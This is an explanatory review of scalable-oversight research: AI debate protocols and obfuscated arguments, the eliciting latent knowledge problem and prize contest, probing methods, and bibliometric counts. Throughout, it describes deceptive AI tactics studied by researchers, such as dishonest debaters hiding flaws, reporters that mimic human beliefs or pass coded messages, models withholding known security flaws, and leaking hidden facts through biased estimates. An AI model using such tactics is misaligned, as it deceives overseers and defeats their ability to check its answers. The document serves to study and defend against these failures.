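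| What the dishonest debater did | How the team changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions about a weak point | Both sides list their claims, and the next round deals only with one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | The honest side may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used a vague phrase in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a little of the debater's score |
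| Exaggerated how likely something was | Scores depend on how accurate each stated probability is |

Cross-examination became the most important of these for later theory. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the ice does displace more water, but the total need not rise. If it means the ice and the air, the air has escaped rather than sunk lower. The argument works only if the phrase changes meaning halfway through, and the honest side struggled to explain this to the judge in 250 characters per turn.

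The new rule let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent used the phrase. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. A developer can save a copy of an AI system, but people can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes for them, such as asking a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

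Barnes and colleagues also argued that cross-examination expanded the class of problems debate could solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano then found that none of their rules stopped a dishonest tactic called the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument that both debaters know contains a flaw, but neither can find it, so the honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere.

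They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding the factors of a number this large is far harder. Suppose the debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, and gives the result of such a test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, chooses a number $X$, and makes two claims:

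1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor the number, by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges until only a factor remained. If the dishonest debater divides the possibilities into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor, at most two of those claims are false, so a judge who checks one at random will find it true at least 998 times in 1,000. The dishonest debater can also make the same objection to the honest proof, that some step must be wrong and nobody knows which.

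In this example a judge could probably tell the two sides apart, since the honest proof is short enough to check in full. Barnes and Christiano said as much, and offered it only as a simple illustration. Their more worrying point was that there seems to be a general recipe. To defend a false statement $F$, pick an unrelated statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and claim both

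$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Exactly one of these claims is false, and identifying it requires knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false. In ordinary language, the debater picks subclaims that sound relevant and would be true about half the time if the main answer were wrong.

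Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions that someone could have checked with that much power anyway. In complexity theory terms, debate between polynomial-time debaters can settle questions in MA, but not all of PSPACE. MA is roughly the class of questions whose answers can be justified by a written argument of manageable length to a fast checker that can use random numbers. But the debaters could write out an argument that short in full and have a model trained to imitate a human check every line.

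This was a serious setback for debate, though the evidence was thin. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the physics arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Experts with more time, or honest debaters with better tactics, might have been more successful.

The post also described obfuscated arguments as a possible limit on amplification. An amplified system might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell a good split from a bad one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions. A post on this was promised in the replies. Years later a reader who couldn't find it asked whether obfuscated arguments were why interest in amplification had declined, but got no answer.

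### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras of Google DeepMind, dropped the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. They presented the paper in 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a problem takes $T$ steps to solve, the honest debater needs roughly $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgment doesn't grow with $T$, so for a legal contract, the judge would look at a few sentences however long the contract was.

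The paper's main theorem allows for human judges who disagree with each other. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks actual raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. But when a debate involves chance, a dishonest Alice could pick "random" outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a wildly unlikely conclusion. The 2018 preprint had left this problem open. In the new protocol, Alice and Bob both contribute to every random number, so neither controls the result.

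The theorem requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to individual judgments. Shifting the probability of each judgment by up to one percentage point must shift the probability of the final answer by at most $K$ points. The number of human judgments then grows with $K^2$. Even with $K = 1$, the published protocol's constants work out to about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one dispute. Someone could probably reduce that number a great deal, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't grow with the length of the task.

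The larger drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that a patient human could check from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues said that obfuscated arguments still prevented anything more ambitious, and left them as an open problem. Their theorems for problems with a written justification cover just MA, the class of problems that Barnes and Christiano had said limited debaters could reach. In the comments on the forum post, a reader had suggested a similar arrangement, in which debaters write up their full arguments and quote short passages from each other's. The reply was that this worked but gave only MA. The conference paper gave precise definitions and proofs for an arrangement of this kind, and showed how little human judgment it needs. We can't tell whether the comment influenced the paper.

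The work returned to the forum in June 2024 with *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which explained the paper and why its limits matter. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps with shortcuts it learned in training, while a version of the solution that people can follow might be as long as the system's entire training data. Alice would then want to expand only the part of the argument that Bob disputes. But that brings back obfuscated arguments, because Bob may not know which part to dispute. One possible answer was for Bob to test Alice on similar problems whose solutions he had planted, for instance by multiplying two primes himself and asking her which range contains a factor. This helped in some cases and failed in others.

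### Estimating where the flaw might be

In May 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, published a sketch of a safety case based on debate for the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs needed a debate protocol that obfuscated arguments couldn't defeat, and human judgments that rewarded correct answers reliably enough across the questions being judged. For the protocol, the sketch relied on a paper that hadn't yet appeared.

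That paper was *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025). Brown-Cohen posted the first version on 16 June. Alice, the prover, still splits her argument into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the next round deals with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true. Alice gains or loses points according to how far off Bob was and whether she got the direction right.

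Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, and wrong once in ten and lose 0.9. On average she gets

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying that 90% is too high works out the same. The obfuscated argument earns her nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

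The problem arises when Alice is honest. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can give the same 90% estimates and insist that exactly one subclaim is false, which would make the conclusion false. His numbers are consistent with each other. Alice can show that the subclaim she picks is certain, but she gains only 0.1. Bob can therefore deny a true conclusion and lose little, and with a hundred subclaims he would lose only a hundredth.

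The paper therefore guarantees a win for honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

For an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the positive studies, so $\rho$ is only 4 however many studies there are.

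In a debate with $d$ levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average if she can answer every subclaim correctly. If she is often wrong about the original question, a Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her below that, whether or not her argument is stable. Training also takes fewer debates when $\rho$ is lower. With ten subclaims at each of four levels, a Bob who challenged subclaims at random would need about 10,000 debates to catch one flaw. With $\rho = 4$, training should get a useful signal after on the order of 256 debates.

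These guarantees do not yet provide a training method. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but the procedure that constructs him requires the right answers, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find him another way. His size also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, and with ten subclaims that factor is about a billion.

The first version's main theorem was also wrong. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found the error and are now coauthors. The July 2026 revision contains their correction.

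### Barnes and the 2025 result

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the paper on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. The error in the theorem did not come up in the first 17 comments, but other limits did. The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar abilities and admitted that the paper hadn't made this clear enough. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias. Irving agreed that this could make the answers unsafe even if the protocol worked as intended, and called it "a big issue".

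Barnes's comment got the most votes. She was "really impressed" by the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed it would change in the next version. Irving wrote that he agreed with her, but the July 2026 revision has the same title.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher on the Institute's safety case, asked Barnes to explain. He argued that if most people had thought obfuscation let a liar win, a protocol that stops the liar should change their minds. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem the other way round, because a judge can stop liars simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in the 2020 post was how to tell those arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate, and she didn't think the new protocol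 solved the post's examples.

Barnes is right about the original question. When an honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the obfuscated ones, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. But they also show that an opponent with limited power can defeat the dishonest arguments, and they identify a class of honest arguments that survive. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts and debate could handle conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence.

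Barnes and Irving also agreed about experiments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply and get the right answer almost every time, as in the 2019 target. She thought it less useful to show a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, because that takes many examples, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving thought the experiments since 2018 (covered in a later section) had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

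### Correct verdicts that reveal too much

Theorists have since found a weakness in debate that remains even when the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater can often win in several ways, and may choose among them for its own reasons. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, studied this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

Their example uses the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice estimates a probability at every step and Bob wins a challenge only if she is off by more than a set margin. Alice could shift her estimates slightly upwards if some unrelated hidden fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, so she still wins the debate. But the transcript then contains information about the hidden fact, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the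 square of the shift's size.

Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent lean across several rounds, which adds work for the judge. This limits the particular trick they studied but doesn't make transcripts safe in general. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which guaranteed only correct verdicts. But a judge who learns carefully selected facts can still form a distorted picture, and a safety case would have to address that too.

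### How the forum post entered the papers

Both main theory papers cite forum posts. The doubly-efficient paper cites *Writeup* for cross-examination and *Debate update* for obfuscated arguments. The prover-estimator paper takes its central problem from *Debate update*, along with evidence that the problem arises in practice. So the theory relies on an informal observation about human physics debates, which nobody had refereed and the team hadn't tested systematically.

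The forum may still have had little influence on what Irving chose to work on. Barnes and Christiano wrote that "Geoffrey and others raised this general problem several years ago", with a link to a Google document that readers couldn't open. The only finding they claimed as new was that dishonest people could often exploit the problem in ordinary language. Irving had worked on the human debates himself, so he didn't need to learn about the problem from a forum. He went on to co-write both theory papers and the safety case.

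The post was more useful to other people because it gave the problem a name and worked examples that outsiders could read and cite, unlike a private document. Later forum posts about research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute link to it. Barnes also probably influenced the final theory paper, whose acknowledgements thank her for "good probing on the stability requirement". Some of that probing took place outside the public thread. In her reply to Pfau, she linked to a document she had written during a discussion with Irving and others.

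## Eliciting latent knowledge: a shared document and a prize contest

By 2021 Christiano was running his non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December, ARC published its first technical report as a Google document. In the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, it linked to the document, invited questions, however basic, for the rest of the month, and mentioned that it was hiring.

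*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argued that debate and amplification would leave a serious problem unsolved even if researchers overcame every other difficulty with them. This helps explain why Christiano moved on from amplification. He had spent some time looking for obstacles to both proposals, and had come to think that the worst ones would remain even if the others were overcome.

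### The diamond and the camera

The document's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake will look as good as one that protects it.

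But to predict that video, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly when people can't be sure.

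Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both answer correctly when the diamond is plainly safe or when a robber carries it off in full view. They disagree only when tampering would fool a person, and those cases aren't in the training data because nobody could label them correctly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them.

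With debate or amplification, AI assistants could help people understand more of the cases. The objection is that ordinary training may discover things that even a fast, automated version of human science could discover only with much more computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. A human simulator could then imitate a person with the best available assistants and still miss any tampering that this person would miss.

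### A proposed solution and the robber who defeats it

The document presents the research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it produces a dishonest reporter. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method. Christiano and colleagues defended this strict standard by arguing that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also said they could test many methods on paper in the time it would take to build one.

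One of the builder's proposals uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the human simulator needs the rest of the predicted video, because the rip will change what a person believes. So the builder penalises the reporter for relying on later parts of the predictor's computation and for doing too much computation of its own.

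The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter could then say "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter can stop earlier than the direct translator, so it gets a smaller penalty, but it will also say the diamond is safe when the robber has taken it.

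Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each of their proposals, though they thought some were weak and that a cleverer method might overcome them. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived all the counterexamples published so far. A proposal could win $50,000 if the Center hadn't considered it before and it was either promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants had until 15 February and could email a rough outline to ask whether they were on the right track. The Center also gave $11,000 to four people for ideas they had proposed before the contest.

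The Alignment Research Center judged the first 30 proposals, from 25 people, in a separate first round. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people shared $70,000, and the largest award was $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on the Center's board.

According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The post sorts the prize-winning proposals into six families and gives the objection to each.

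| Idea | Names or teams credited | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | 16 | Hide a code in answers about things nobody can check |
| Penalise reading too much of the predictor's state | 6 | Work out what people will believe, which may take less reading than the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | 3 | Switch to simulating people when a predictor starts to represent the world in a new way |
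| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | Use a simulation of human beliefs to do the compressing |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's states are similar | 1 | Exploit predictors in which a small internal change means a large change in the world |
| Alter the predictor's state and check that the answers change sensibly | 1 | Detect the alteration and invent suitable answers |

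The most popular idea was to give the reporter's answers to a second AI, which has to use them for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help the second AI more than answers that simulate human beliefs. But a reporter could vary its wording to pass the second AI a coded message. Proposals that this trick defeated got an honourable mention at most. Proposals that prevented it, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers, could win a prize. Even then, a reporter might still hide a code in its claims about something irrelevant, like events on the far side of the moon.

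The organisers said that the number and quality of entries surprised them, and that several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and they wrote that they "underestimated how much convergence there would be". Soon afterwards Mark Xu, one of the document's three authors, told a reader that the Center had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick. He put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three.

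### What the contest drew in

The contest attracted far more entries than an earlier one on the same forum, the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019. That prize received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong's page on it. The ELK contest was probably easier to enter because it asked a much narrower question and gave worked examples of good and bad answers. It also had a well-known advocate in Karnofsky, whose EA Forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* urged readers to take part. He later estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He didn't think his proposals were real progress on alignment, but he had come to understand the document well enough to "nitpick it".

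The Center counted that as success. It stated in the contest rules that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it wasn't trying to reward only new ideas. But some of the winners already knew the field. Beth Barnes, who had led much of the work on human debates, shared a prize with Nate Thomas. Carl Shulman, who is thanked in the original document for helpful discussions, also won one. So we can't tell from the prize list how many new researchers the contest produced.

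It is hard to tell why the entries converged. The Center may have already thought of most of the good ideas. But the entrants had all read the same long document, and had been told in the rules that better training data probably wouldn't be enough and that they should look for penalties based on the model's internal structure. People given the same instructions and examples tend to have similar ideas, even if better ones exist.

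The format also excluded some kinds of contribution. Entrants proposed methods on paper, so there was no prize for an experiment on a real model. They could argue that a counterexample was impossible or inconsistent, but not that it was too unlikely to matter, so people who thought this worst-case standard was a mistake had little reason to enter.

The Center judged answers to its own question, and admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It published summaries rather than all the entries, though entrants could post their own. In the comments, one entrant objected that the counterexample to his category didn't apply to his proposal, and an organiser replied that he might have misunderstood the proposal. The forum let the entrant object publicly, but the Center had already said it didn't plan to correct mistakes.

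### Looking for knowledge inside language models

Machine-learning researchers soon took up the problem in a different form. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) cited the Google document in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and took part of their framing from it. No conference had accepted the document, but their paper appeared at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They also thanked Christiano and Barnes for discussions, so they didn't depend on the document alone.

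They wrote that the Center's problem, ELK, was a worst-case theoretical one, while theirs was an empirical one that people could make progress on with existing models.

Their method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text). They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Nobody tells the probe the right answer. Training only makes it minimise

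$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the total is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while setting both probabilities to 0.5 gives 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things inside a model besides truth would be this consistent. They called the method contrast-consistent search.

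Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Without the one model that had trained on most of the questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. The formula gives the same result for a probe that is always right and one that is always wrong, so they counted each probe's answers either as given or reversed, whichever was more accurate.

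In a test closer to ELK, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the models, and correctly answered questions had much the same effect as wrongly answered ones. UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because the model was concealing knowledge.

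### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula doesn't pick out truth. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter "z", if it outputs 1 and 0 when the property holds and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

This proves only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues, who worked mostly at Google DeepMind, also checked which probes training produces. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them had instead learned to identify perfectly which of the two words a review contained.

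In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and included her opinion, which was random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is much like the human simulator, because the probe detects what someone believes rather than what is true. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods of this kind to have the same problem.

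The prompts were artificial, and the probes did well on the original ones. But the results remove the main reason to trust a probe when nobody can check it, which is the only situation where ELK matters. Fabien Roger and Scott Emmons had raised related doubts earlier in 2023, in forum posts that the paper cites. Vikrant Varma, one of its lead authors, had shared a prize in the ELK contest. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to repair the method by keeping the probe from picking up prominent but irrelevant features.

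### Models with a truthful side and an untruthful side

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that labelled examples help a good deal. They worked with EleutherAI, an open research group whose project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, credits the Center with identifying the problem. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For example, a model checking addition for "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 31 + 24 = 65 true and 31 + 24 = 55 false.

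The most relevant test trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and then used them on Bob's hard ones. Alice's answers were both true and what the model was about to output, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's questions, the model's output differed from the truth. The best probes mostly followed the truth, recovering 75% of the gap between a probe trained to follow Bob and one trained to follow the truth. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on the same examples, but only 15% when trained on all the unlabelled examples, which is how the method was meant to be used.

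This is encouraging, because the Center's document had left open which of the two reporters training would produce, and here training usually produced the honest one. But each model had learned to give the right answer to Alice and a wrong one to Bob, so the right answer was still readily available inside the model when it answered Bob. Mallen and colleagues also needed questions whose answers people know in order to score the probes. An AI system that understands the world in unfamiliar terms might be much harder to read.

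The Center originally used the name ELK for the search for a training method that works however the AI thinks. Mallen and colleagues use it for a different problem, finding patterns in activations that track the truth.

### Newer work, mostly on easier versions

Most of the 2026 papers also study an easier problem. *MechELK* (2026) defines latent knowledge as knowledge that a model contains but doesn't faithfully express, and reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This helps correct a model's mistakes, but people can already check the answers in these cases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states, to reveal the model's latent knowledge.

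The models in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the Center's example. They withhold an answer only when they predict that the overseer doesn't know it, and their training makes them resist attempts to extract it. A model that scans code for security flaws might not report one so that it can exploit it later. This is a harder test than Bob's mistakes, since whether the model withholds an answer depends on what the overseer knows. Passing it still wouldn't guarantee success on other models. The paper's author list includes a Mary Phuong, which is also the name of one of the 2022 prizewinners.

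*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives an idea from some contest entrants. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then asks it to behave as if the overseer were ideal. The Center objected in 2022 that a model might learn how real overseers behave at each level of quality, and then behave badly when asked about a level no real overseer could reach. The new method can be useful without overcoming that objection in every possible world, but it would have to do so to solve the original problem.

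Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) returned to the original problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI reads reports of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measured the sunshine, so nobody can correct the AI's answers about it. They proved that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that predicts which answers the evaluators would accept scores the same as an honest one.

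The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't cover methods that examine how a system reaches its answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that using information beyond behaviour "seems necessary", and the proof, four and a half years later, supports this claim, which is one of the document's main ones.

### The Center's turn to heuristic explanations

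By the end of 2022 the Alignment Research Center was following an approach that wasn't among the contest's six winning families. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the example of the diamond in the vault, but dropped the attempt to train an honest reporter directly. Instead, it proposed checking whether the predictor shows the diamond on camera for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is in the vault. If the robber has rigged the camera, the predicted video looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, and the system can raise an alarm.

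This requires an explanation of the predictor's behaviour that a computer can use even if no person can understand it. A full mathematical proof would be too difficult for a large neural network, so the Center turned to heuristic explanations, which are more like careful estimates. They treat things as independent until someone points out a connection. For example, if two alarms each stay silent on 99% of nights, a first estimate is that both stay silent on about 98%. If the alarms turn out to share a power cable, the estimate should change.

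Mallen and colleagues tested a simpler form of anomaly detection on their quirky models. They recorded how the probes responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions that produced unusual responses. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, the detector rated Bob's as more unusual about 95% of the time. But the detector used an ordinary statistical measure of distance, not an explanation of why the model answered as it did, so the experiment didn't test heuristic explanations.

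The original problem was still open in mid-2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI that makes predictions without having goals of its own and states in words the hidden facts it relies on. The paper acknowledges that this elicits only the knowledge an AI can put into words and that ELK is "not fully resolved", but its safety guarantees are meant to hold without a full solution.

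## Counts of papers, posts and citations

The histories of amplification, debate and ELK follow a few people closely. Other researchers have counted papers and posts across the whole field, which can show how much people wrote, when, and where they published it. But each team had to decide where to search and what to count as safety research, and those decisions affected the results more than readers might guess from the precise figures.

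### Forum posts and arXiv papers up to 2022

Kirchner and colleagues made the count most relevant to the forums. They downloaded 2,138 Alignment Forum posts in March 2022 and compared them with 707 alignment papers on arXiv. Their count predates ChatGPT and most of the experiments on debate between language models.

Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort the documents by topic. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and documents on similar subjects got similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so for those the team used the first two to five paragraphs. A standard clustering method, k-means, then divided the documents into five groups. The team chose a name for each group by looking at who had written most in it, and checked the names against the words that recurred.

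| Group | Documents | Most prolific author | Where most of it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | Alignment Forum |

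The group sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 documents in the two collections, so they are best treated as approximate. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledged that the choice of five groups was partly subjective.

They concluded that theoretical research tended to appear on the Forum and applied research on arXiv. Oversight isn't one of the five groups, so it is hard to say whether this held for it. Christiano is among the most prolific authors in both tool alignment and value alignment, so writing on amplification and debate is probably spread over at least those two groups. Debate doesn't fit the pattern well, because its complexity theory first appeared in an arXiv preprint and the experiments with human debaters appeared on the Forum.

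The pattern may also reflect two separate communities. The top two authors in the agent alignment group, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, are Berkeley professors who work on robot learning, and they would probably have used arXiv for any topic. So the finding doesn't show that people who could easily have used either venue chose the Forum for theory.

A more serious problem was that the first version of the data showed the number of arXiv papers dropping sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected their own collection, because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added newer papers by hand. They trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 papers from 1,679 others that those papers cited, and ran it on arXiv's AI section. This added 4,621 papers, and the drop disappeared. In the expanded data, the number of arXiv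 papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The correction also changed the ratio from three forum posts for every arXiv paper to about two and a half papers for every post. The new ratio isn't reliable either. Given one alignment paper and one of the other cited papers, the classifier ranks the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time, so many of the 4,621 papers may not be alignment research.

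The collection includes 14 blogs but omits Christiano's ai-alignment.com, the most important source for amplification. His early posts enter the data only because he later reposted them on the Forum. His HCH post would therefore get a later date than the amplification preprint, although it is nearly three years older.

### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026. Using titles and abstracts, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics.

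| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Scalable oversight accounts for 164 of these papers, or 7% of the safety total. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 657, four times as many. Alignment training has 457, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes) has 298.

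At least 100 of the 164 oversight papers must have appeared in 2023 or later. From 2019 to 2022 the conferences accepted only 114 safety papers on all topics, and at most about 60 of those could have been on oversight, because adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. The conferences were publishing very little on oversight while Forum readers were arguing about amplification, obfuscated arguments and ELK. This agrees with the case histories, in which blogs and preprints came first. It doesn't show that the blogs caused the later papers, since conference papers on safety in general multiplied after 2022.

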